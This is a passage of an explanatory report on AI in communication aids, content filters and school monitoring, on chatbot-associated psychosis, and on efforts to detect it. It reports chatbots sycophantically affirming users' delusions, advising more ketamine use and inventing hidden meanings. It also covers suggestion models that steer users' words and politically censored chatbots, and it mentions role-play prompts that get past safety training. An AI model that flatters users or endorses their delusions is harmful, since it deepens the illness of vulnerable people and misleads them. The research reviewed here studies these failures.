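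He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. He averaged 42 words a minute with accepted suggestions and 31 without, but his speeds varied widely, and he may have accepted suggestions mainly when they were easy to use. His unaided speed is far above the usual range because he can type on an ordinary on-screen keyboard. Gordon might save more time per sentence, though he would have to stop spelling to read each suggestion.

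Some suggestions let Weinberg sound more like himself. The model mixed Spanish and English as he does, and when he began to explain what a knish is, it supplied a definition in his casual tone. He felt it helped him shine at a work meeting. He rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

Other effects were less welcome. Once, the model finished his sentence about someone's research with an accurate detail he had not intended to mention, and he accepted it. Over time he noticed that the suggestions were drawing conversations towards familiar subjects, such as his religious background when he was chatting about the weekend. People reading over his shoulder sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it, and a friend admitted always wondering whether he or the AI was talking.

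Logging also changed what he said before a model existed to make suggestions. He swore less and held back dark jokes because he did not want the model to learn them. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app. The researchers then removed offensive messages from the training data, partly because he did not trust the model to use such language at the right moment. As a result, the model was politer than he was. This is one person's experience, and because he helped to design the system, he had more control over it than most users would have over theirs.

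A supplier can also change a communication aid without asking the user. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weinberg spent months refining a synthetic voice that reflected his Argentine background. The supplier, ElevenLabs, then updated its model, and the voice began to change accent mid-sentence.

Some users question whether AI and brain implants should define the future of communication aids. In the manifesto *Imagining alternative futures with augmentative and alternative communication*, Sellwood, McLeod and colleagues (2024), three of whom use communication aids, want disabled people to have the final say over which technologies work for them. They also reject complete independence as the goal, since every conversation depends on at least two people. On this view, a friend who repeats a user's unclear speech for others is a legitimate part of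 communication.

### Speed as a form of autonomy

Insisting that users write every word can also silence them. Someone who needs 40 seconds for a sentence may be unable to interrupt a doctor, correct a relative or object before a meeting moves on. In *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024) see a strong argument that faster and more accurate output gives users more agency because it lets them communicate more. Gordon may have more control over his life if he accepts an approximate sentence in time to stop his family from deciding something for him than if he spells out a perfect one too late.

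This argument is convincing when the user can choose how much help to take. Gordon may be happy with any polite sentence when he orders lunch, but the exact words matter when he complains about his carer. If the device always offers something cheerful first, complaining takes him longer than pretending to be content, and the time he saves on easy messages does not make up for that.

*Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller, 2024) reports on a workshop at a British conference. Participants saw many benefits in AI but worried about bias and wanted users to have real authorship of what it produced. They broadly supported a code of practice but had questions about how to design one and what to put in it.

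A code of practice could address problems that users have already met. It could require a quick way to turn suggestions off and a way to hide them from people watching the screen. It could also let users see and correct any profile that someone else had written about them, decide which conversations the device stores, and keep an old voice or model after an update. These measures would help little unless users could also reject a suggestion quickly, because many would let an unwanted suggestion stand if refusing it took a minute.

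### Speech brain implants

Locked-in syndrome leaves people almost completely paralysed but still able to think normally, and some can't reliably control even their eye movements. Speech brain implants could give them another way to communicate. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) cites two systems that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, several times the usual speed of a communication aid, but with about one word in four wrong in both.

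Because a language model helps choose the words, it shares control of the sentence with the user. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that the user needs. *Executory control* covers whether the device speaks and what it should express. *Guidance control* is the ability to shape the sentence as it forms. A person who can start and stop the device but cannot shape its sentences has only executory control.

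Guidance is difficult because people often start a sentence before they know how it will end. If the decoder produces something close, the user may think, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that accepting near-misses could gradually influence how users think and see themselves. Nobody has shown this with implants, but biased autocomplete has shifted writers' opinions. Removing the language model, however, would mostly produce more wrong words, because today's signals are imperfect.

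The device might also say something the user never meant to say aloud. Hearing speech activates some of the same brain areas as producing it, so a decoder could mistake another person's words for the user's. It could also voice inner speech, the silent talking that many people do in their heads. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University reported decoding sentences that people with implants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The implants also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been told to produce, such as numbers while they counted shapes on a screen.

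Kunz and colleagues tested two protections for private thoughts. They trained a decoder meant for attempted speech to ignore inner speech. They kept a decoder meant for inner speech off until the user thought of a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. The password controls when decoding starts, but it cannot separate private thoughts from those the user means to share after that.

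Another safeguard is to show users the text before the device speaks it. This lets them stop a mistake, but it makes conversation slower and less natural. The delay is easier to justify for a medical decision than for a joke. Freudenburg and colleagues also describe a proposal to let users choose between language models, such as a formal and an informal one, which would give them some guidance control without making them check every sentence.

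### Consent, testimony and children's views

Some researchers hope that implants will let people with locked-in syndrome consent to treatment. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that a language model's contribution could call that consent into question, and the stakes are highest in decisions about whether to continue life-sustaining treatment.

Suppose a doctor asks Gordon whether he wants a ventilator when his breathing fails. A plain "no" may be entirely his. A suggested reply such as "No, I've talked it over with my family and I'm at peace with it" is dangerous because it attributes reasons to him that he may not have. The doctor would do better to turn off the suggestions, ask the question again in the opposite form so that a habitual "yes" would stand out, and let Gordon spell out a reason at his own pace. Talking again on another day would help show whether his answer was settled.

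Testimony needs similar care. The false allegations of abuse produced through facilitated communication show how much harm a misattributed message can do. But people who cannot speak may really have been abused, and rejecting everything they say through an AI system would protect the abuser. It is better to keep the witness's own input separate from the text the model added, and to ask open questions about facts that the interviewer doesn't know and the device has no access to. The court could then rely on a few words that clearly came from the witness and give less weight to the model's additions.

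A child may not yet have a finished thought for the device to express. Griffiths and colleagues describe how a child learning to use an aid needs extra time to produce a message within a conversation, and also needs time and experience to work out what they think, which may take months. A language model can shorten only the time needed to produce a message, and if it offers an adult sentence too early, it may leave the child less time to work out what they think.

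A nine-year-old might select the symbols for "school" and "bad", and the device might offer "I had a bad day at school because the other children were mean". The child may accept this because it sounds right, or because an adult looks pleased, even if the real trouble was a noisy dining hall. Griffiths and colleagues base their warning on how children learn language, and no experiment has yet measured the effect. Children also miss out on practice if they are too slow to join in conversations. A device that offered single words such as "noisy", "lonely" and "tired" would still save the child some effort, and an adult could then ask what happened.

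## Filtering and monitoring what people say

Unlike communication aids and writing assistants, which supply words, filters and monitoring systems restrict them, usually on behalf of someone other than the writer, such as Callum's school. These systems can block or rewrite messages. Even when they only monitor messages, people may censor themselves.

### Blocking, rewriting and watching

Blocking is the easiest form of filtering to notice. On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, a blocked message appears as a row of hash marks. If a player swears while warning a friend about a monster, the friend doesn't see the warning. School software can also block a chatbot's answers. Securly, an American company that sells filters to schools, lets districts decide which questions a chatbot should not answer. Klein (2026) reports in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School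 Technology* that a pupil who asks about the dose of a medicine is advised to ask a trusted adult.

Rewriting a message keeps the conversation going but changes what the sender said. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a system that automatically replaces swearing, turning "Hurry tf up!" into "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the text has changed, and the company admits that the system won't always rephrase things perfectly. Losing a swear word does little harm, but if a filter softened "he keeps hurting me" to "he keeps annoying me" without notice, the reader would have no reason to ask what had happened.

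Monitoring affects what people write because they expect someone to read it, but it doesn't alter or block the messages they send. When the filter blocks one of Callum's messages, he knows and can try other words. But if he never writes the message because a teacher might read it, nobody finds out that it is missing.

### How a classifier scores a message

A text classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. For each new message, it calculates a number, x, which is higher when the text resembles the harmful examples. It usually converts x into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x), so an x of 0 gives 0.5 and an x of 2 gives 0.88. The filter acts on any message that scores above a threshold. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives 0.5 or 0.6 as the usual threshold for four common classifiers. In that study, each classifier scored replies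 without the comments they answered, although a reply can mean something quite different in context.

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.62 to Callum's message "I'm dead if mum sees this mark" and 0.58 to a classmate's message "nobody would notice if I wasn't here". With a threshold of 0.6, it reports Callum's joke and misses the classmate's serious message. With a threshold of 0.5 it reports both, and with 0.7 it reports neither. No threshold would report only the serious message, because the classifier gave the joke a higher score.

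*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 online comments, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 196 | 120 |
| Other comments | 118 | 3,566 |

The classifier labeled 94% of the comments correctly, but 38% of those it flagged were harmless, and it missed 38% of the toxic ones.

False alarms outnumber correct alerts when real danger is rare. If one message in 1,000 showed that a pupil was in danger, 100,000 messages would include 100 serious ones. A filter with the same error rates would catch about 62 of them but also flag about 3,200 harmless messages, so about 98% of its alerts would be false.

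Many newer filters use a language model that reads a written policy and decides whether a message breaks it. Depending on the model, the errors can be mostly false alarms or mostly missed harmful messages. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. The more recent GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10% and missed 19%. When a person reviewed the cases a model was least sure about, the error rate on the remaining cases fell for every model ranked, but by very different amounts.

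### Whose words filters get wrong

In 2019, research teams led by Maarten Sap and Thomas Davidson found that hate speech classifiers were more likely to flag African American English. Later studies found the same problem with neutral or positive talk about disability, according to *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025). Much of this comes from the training data, in which hateful messages often name the groups they target, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate speech.

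Commercial filters still had this fault in 2024, when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half were toxic, and it did similarly badly with statements about disabled people. Most of the services also missed a lot of hate speech against disabled people, particularly when it contained no slurs. A filter could therefore remove disabled people's harmless posts while missing much of the hate speech against them.

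Newer models seem to handle simple mentions of a group much better. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current Chinese models on sentences that differed only in which of seven groups they named, including disabled people. Differences in false alarms between the groups largely disappeared, but two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. One model also flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. The test sentences were short and artificial, so real posts may cause more errors.

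Filters still misjudge reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves out of friendship or pride. The meaning of such a word depends on who is speaking, which a filter often can't tell from the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems based on language models, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts that people from the relevant communities had judged. The systems' agreement with those judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on a slur that Black people have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than posts. Telling another system, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language was allowed made it more lenient towards hostile uses too.

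The clearest recent evidence on dialect concerns rewriting. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a choice of continuations for "But I ain't doing no dishes", and five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Preference training may contribute, since *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often score African American English lower than mainstream English. Neither study measured how often current filters block the dialect. But when two versions of a message differed only in dialect, the six models labeled them differently (as positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of cases, so a filter built on these models might also treat the two versions differently.

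### Schools and prisons

Gaggle, one of the largest school monitoring companies, tracks about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 American districts, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. Its software scans what they write and search for on school devices and accounts, day and night. It sends a screenshot of anything worrying to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it may be serious. If nobody at the school answers in an emergency, Gaggle may call the police. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies. Twelve reported monitoring pupils around the clock, but only six reported having a human review team.

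Companies rarely publish false-alarm rates. The figures below come from Bryan and Lurye's investigation and from Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*.

| District | Gaggle alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of enrolment | Many were serious, but others concerned stories, essays and jokes |
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | Staff judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
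| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation cases |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |

The worst harms came from what adults did with the alerts. In Tennessee, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning. Her family said officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, but Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. In Vancouver, the alerts may have revealed to staff that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. The district later released almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents to reporters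 by mistake.

Prisons monitor phone calls in a similar way. Securus Technologies, an American company that runs prison phone services, has trained an AI model on years of prisoners' calls and messages. According to Scripps News, the company's president told MIT Technology Review that the model could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". The company credits its AI system with helping to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity (Business of Tech, 2025), but the reports include no false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the company can judge how many ordinary calls the system wrongly flags.

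### What people stop saying

When Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, learned about Gaggle, she stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious", she told Bryan and Lurye. Her worry was plausible, because some filters use word lists that remove any text containing sexual terms, whatever the context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such lists also remove sex education and harmless mentions of body parts.

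Adults censor themselves too. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled people censored themselves after platforms wrongly removed their posts. Tobias Weinberg did the same while he was logging what he typed on his communication aid.

This is good evidence that the effect exists, but nobody has shown how common it is among monitored pupils. The effect is also hard to separate from the one schools want. After Roblox introduced warnings and time-outs, the number of filtered messages fell by 5%. Some players may have become more polite, while others may have said less or found spellings that the filter missed. A school counsellor in Vancouver said that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that pupils "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged".

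Monitoring is most intrusive when it reaches words that the writer decided not to send. IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?* describes an Arizona school that suspended a pupil for a joke about a school shooting, which he had typed in an email and then deleted. A deleted draft may be closer to a thought than to a statement, and people have a right not to disclose their thoughts. Securus's aim of detecting crimes that people are only contemplating raises the same problem.

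### Chatbots under political rules

A government can also restrict what a chatbot tells people. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and tested them on an earlier model from the company, DeepSeek-V3, which censored about 13% of them. In one of the study's two categories of censorship, most of the responses concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. The 13% figure is not the rate for ordinary political questions, because the study used only prompts that R1 had censored. Newer models may also behave differently.

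A slanted answer is harder to detect than a refusal, which at least shows users that something is missing so they can look elsewhere. A pupil who asks for help with an essay on Chinese history could receive a fluent account that leaves out the massacre, then submit it as their own view. The omission would be overreach even if every sentence were true, because the pupil never agreed to let a government choose which facts to include.

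### The case for monitoring

Some children in danger tell no adult, and a message may be the only sign. Klein reports, from Securly data, that one pupil asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly identified the pupil and informed the district. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's founder told IndyStar that the median time between a pupil typing a suicide note and a call to the school is about seven minutes.

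Supporters can accept that most alerts are false. If a false alarm does harm C and a missed emergency does harm M, reporting a message is justified when the probability of real danger is above C/(C + M). If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even a 1% chance justifies an alert. This argument is strong when a false alarm means a short, kind conversation with a counsellor, but C is much larger when it may mean a night in a cell. If C were ten times as large, the required probability would rise to about 9%.

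The calculation also assumes that an alert brings help. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 study of school monitoring for the research organisation RAND, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. The study found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Some alerts have probably saved lives, since they have led adults to pupils during suicide attempts. But no independent research shows that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence, and success stories leave out pupils who stopped writing about their problems. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest for a narrow system that looks for immediate danger and alerts people trained to help, and much weaker for recording everything a child types at home.

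### Knowledge, appeal and another channel

Whether monitoring is fair to the people it covers depends largely on whether they know about it, can challenge a mistake and have another way to communicate.

Pupils who know that they are being monitored can use the monitoring to ask for help. A pupil near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking used the monitoring software Gaggle to communicate with school staff, knowing that they would read the messages. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher who didn't know that the school was testing Gaggle promised a pupil confidentiality for an assignment on mental health. The software alerted officials to what the pupil had disclosed, and the district later stopped using it. Promises of privacy can also mislead pupils. Gaggle now sells a chatbot that it describes as an "anonymous" space backed by human reviewers, but in the company's invented sample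 conversation, the chatbot calls the pupil by name.

Pupils often have trouble challenging a mistake. In Lawrence, Gaggle deleted photography students' work after wrongly detecting nudity, and only students with their own copies could show the error. Current and former students are suing the district, which few pupils could do over a false alarm. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge has ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for breaking the state's open records law.

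Having a private channel depends partly on money. A child with their own phone can use it to ask a private question, while one who has only a school laptop cannot. Prisoners have even less choice. As Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* points out, phone calls are often their only way to talk with their families. They hear that Securus records their calls, but probably don't know that it may use the recordings to train an AI model.

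Callum knows that his school has a filter, but not what it looks for. He writes to a friend that his brother will kill him for losing a bike, and an hour later a teacher comes to his desk. She is kind, and they clear it up in five minutes, so the school thinks the false alarm did almost no harm. But Callum has learned that messages about home bring a teacher, and if he ever becomes frightened of his brother, he may not write about it.

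The school could tell Callum and his parents what the software scans and who reads the alerts. It could have someone read the whole conversation before approaching him, and let him correct any errors in the record. Above all, he needs a counsellor he can visit without writing anything first, because the filter can't report a message he decides not to write.

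## Why the causes remain unclear

A woman with no history of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) went several days without sleep while using ChatGPT heavily. She became convinced that her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself and that the chatbot could help her unlock it. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco treated her, and the university describes hers as probably the first such clinical case in a peer-reviewed journal (UCSF, 2026).

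The statement that a flattering chatbot made someone ill combines three claims: that the chatbot changed the person, that flattery was the feature responsible, and that something identifiable inside the model produced the flattery. Each needs different evidence. Researchers have the best experiments on the third, because they can alter a model and rerun it, which they cannot do with a person.

### Did the chatbot change the person?

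The woman's other risk factors were lack of sleep, a prescribed stimulant and a tendency towards magical thinking. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin note in *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of the evidence, that she relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and returning to the chatbot. Either change could have caused the relapse.

There are four main explanations for cases like hers. They differ in what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

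| Explanation | Without the chatbot, the person would have | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the illness | Stayed well | Heavy use leads to more new cases, even among people with no known risk factors |
| It triggers the illness in people at risk | Stayed well, perhaps for good | Heavy use leads to more new cases, but only among people with risk factors |
| It worsens the illness | Become ill anyway, but later or less severely | Heavy users become ill sooner or more severely, but over many years no more of them become ill |
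| It merely records the illness | Become equally ill, perhaps with different delusions | Symptoms come before heavy use, and their course does not depend on the chatbot's replies |

It can take years to tell whether AI use triggered an illness or worsened one that was already developing. Someone who becomes ill at 26 instead of 30 looks like an extra case until the comparison group reaches 30.

People have long built new technology into their delusions, which lends some support to the idea that chatbots merely reflect an existing illness. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* considers the recent cases a modern form of familiar illness. But it also argues that chatbots make it easier for technology to go along with a delusion, which means they could still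 make the illness worse.

Illness may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at UCSF, has a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, but the showers do not cause the mania. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in a first psychotic episode often use search engines early on to look up what they are experiencing, and chatbots can now replace those searches.

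*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. People who scored high on a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. But among those who had tried it, 22% of the high scorers used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. The survey took place at one point in time, so heavy use could have come before or after the symptoms. Something else, such as loneliness, could also have caused both.

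Even with reverse causation, where people turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, the chatbot could still make them worse. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a model's flattery and false statements.

**Self-selection and the missing comparison group.** The chat logs and the 185 reports came from people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Augustin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as heavily and stay well. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any group that large will be psychotic or manic in a given week. Without a figure for similar people who do not use chatbots, we cannot tell whether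 half a million is more than we should expect.

Hospital records avoid some of this self-selection. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and brought on new symptoms in three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

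This is some evidence that chatbots worsen psychotic illness, particularly early on. But the evidence depends on what clinicians chose to write down, and they may ask new patients more about their recent habits. All the patients in the comparison already had a psychotic disorder, so the study cannot show whether chatbots make people more likely to develop one.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that if chatbots could produce psychosis from nothing, we might expect to see far more clinical cases. This argument counts against a large effect but not a small one. If 300 people in a city develop psychosis in an ordinary year and chatbots add ten, nobody would notice the increase, because chance alone typically moves the yearly total up or down by about 17.

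Drug use and lost sleep are alternative explanations for harm attributed to a chatbot, but they can also be part of how the chatbot causes it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice. A study that controlled for ketamine use would also remove part of the chatbot's effect.

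*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may still have made the episode worse.

Of the four explanations, worsening has the most support, and the idea that chatbots cause psychosis in people with no predisposition has the least. But Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established a causal link. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) therefore prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis".

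### Which feature was responsible?

The cluster of harms that Morrin and colleagues found between April and September 2025 has at least three possible causes: growing chatbot use, the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of cross-chat memory.

If growing use were the only cause, cases should rise steadily. The sycophantic GPT-4o update should cause a sudden rise, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, so it cannot easily explain harm that began in August unless the ordinary GPT-4o was nearly as sycophantic. The memory feature remained in place, so it could explain a cluster of cases lasting six months, but so could anything else that lasted all summer.

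The cluster may also be partly due to how the reports were collected. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date of onset, and people may have been more willing to report recent harm. The form closed in February 2026, so someone whose trouble began in December had little time to recognise and report it.

Bergson and colleagues' hospital data have a similar problem. Of their 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But that period makes up more than half of the months they searched, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

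Separating the effects of these features would require changing them one at a time. If tone, memory and model each have an old and a new version, there are eight possible combinations, but outsiders can compare only two of them when a company updates all three together. The effect of one feature may also depend on another. Remembering a user's delusion might do little harm if the model gently questions it. Flattery may be less convincing from a chatbot that has no memory of the user.

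Augustin and colleagues suspect that three features act together: copying the user's way of writing, generating highly personal content, and sycophancy. All three can appear in the same exchange. One man asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his perceptiveness, then claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies.

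*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulated conversations in which only the chatbot's sycophancy varied and the user revised beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Delusional spirals still occurred. Sycophancy could therefore be enough in principle to cause them, even in a careful reasoner, but the simulation cannot show that sycophancy harmed Torres or anyone else.

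In real conversations, the user also affects how the chatbot behaves. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) demonstrates this with a board game. The researchers reworded players' messages to an AI assistant but kept the game position and the earlier conversation the same. The assistant gave more direct answers when the message was a direct request for the next move, and described the board more when it was a question about the previous move. If players who received direct answers later played worse alone, the cause might be the answers or the kind of player who asks for them. Likewise, someone who is becoming deluded may write in a way that draws out stranger replies.

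Mehta and colleagues' evidence that the chatbots influenced users rests on timing. Their method, Granger causality, tests whether a series of events can be predicted better from its own past and another series' past than from its own past alone. A falling barometer passes this test because it helps predict storms, but it doesn't cause them. The test also cannot show what a different reply would have done. Contradicting a delusion often fails, so a chatbot that disagreed might not have helped.

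### What happens inside the model?

As a language model processes text, it calculates thousands of numbers called activations at each of its layers. Interpretability researchers study these activations to learn how a model produces its behaviour, often by looking for a *direction*, a pattern that accompanies a particular trait. They can measure how strongly the pattern is present, and they can add or remove it to see whether the replies change. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy.

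Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a model's whole character in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. The *assistant axis* is the difference between the activations for the model's normal helpful character and those for the average role. A low reading means the model has moved away from its normal character.

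The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. Drift was associated with a higher risk of harmful replies, but it is not harmful in itself. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the models' normal character, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

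To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues stopped the reading from falling below a set minimum:

new activations = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the current activations, v is the axis (with length 1), h·v is the reading and τ is the minimum. With a minimum of 5, the formula adds 2 along the axis when the reading is 3 and changes nothing when it is 7. Applying the formula reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training, with no loss on tests of general ability.

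In one test conversation, a user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried. The unaltered model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," while the restricted model was more cautious. This is good evidence that the axis influences what the model writes. But the researchers replayed the same user messages both times, so the test cannot show how a person would have responded to the better replies.

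The cause of the drift is less clear. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, which suggests that the models were largely reacting to that message. In Mehta and colleagues' logs, by contrast, the chatbots' own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining delusions. The findings may be compatible, since one concerns a model's character and the other the content of its messages, but nobody has measured both in the same conversations. Drift also occurs outside emotional conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) found it in many of 23 leading models during coding sessions far longer than Lu and colleagues' conversations.

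Sycophancy has more than one mechanism. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used questions that small models answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong answer. In a Llama model, the user's opinion began to affect the calculation around layer 12, and the model settled on an answer later, from layer 17 onward. A few attention heads, which move information between words, carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads made the model abandon its correct answer.

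*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement follow different directions in a model's later layers. But detecting these differences does not guarantee that researchers can change one behavior without affecting the others. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) pushed a small model away from agreement. This cut its sycophantic agreement by 89%, mostly on matters of taste such as whether cats are better than dogs. It also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, even though the model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement.

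The names researchers give to directions can also mislead. Researchers had reported directions for emotions such as desperation in one of Anthropic's Claude models. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of that kind of evidence using only simple statistics about which words tend to appear together, so a "desperation" direction might partly track words such as "arrest" and "jobless".

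These experiments mostly used small or older open models, and the sycophancy tests had clear right answers or trivial subjects. When Ines asks whether two girls dislike her, researchers have no correct answer to compare with the reply. No one outside OpenAI can examine the activations of GPT-4o, the model involved in most of the known spirals.

### Missing data and unethical experiments

AI companies hold much of the evidence that could settle these questions. Outside researchers had to ask people to donate their chat logs, and Mehta and colleagues could not tell which model eight of the 19 donors had mainly used. A company can look up the model, whether memory was on and when each update arrived. It can also study the heavy users who stayed well.

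Companies do not usually have their users' medical records. UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment. The study could show whether symptoms came before heavy use, which would help test for reverse causation.

The most direct experiment would randomly assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that affirms delusions or one that does not, but this would be unethical. Researchers could instead give some users an extra protection and leave the rest with the ordinary product.

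Such a trial would have to be enormous, because new delusions are rare. If one heavy user in 10,000 developed a delusion each year and the protection halved that rate, a year-long trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a large chatbot company could run such a trial, and it would be testing whether its own product makes people ill.

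## Detecting overreach

A company can notice that its chatbot agrees with delusions without knowing what causes psychosis. It can test a model before release, monitor conversations once people are using it, and follow some of those people for months. Tests show how a model replies, but not how its replies affect users. Monitoring covers real users, but only what they type. Follow-up studies can assess users directly, but they are slow and can easily miss harm to a small group.

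### Replaying real conversations

The simplest safety test is to send a model one worrying message and check the reply. Recent models do very well on such tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 99.3% of requests involving a clear risk, such as someone in crisis asking about methods of self-harm. But delusional spirals develop over hundreds of messages, few of which would look alarming alone.

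Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested models on real conversations instead. They took 589 conversation histories, most of them about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The test works like this:

1. The researchers give a new model the start of a history, up to and including one of the user's messages.
2. The model writes the next reply.
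3. Another model, GPT-5.1, acts as judge. It scores the reply from 0 to 10 for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.
4. The behaviour counts as present if the score reaches a cutoff, which is 5, 7 or 9 depending on the behaviour.
5. The researchers discard the reply and move on to the user's next message, keeping the original chatbot's replies in the history.

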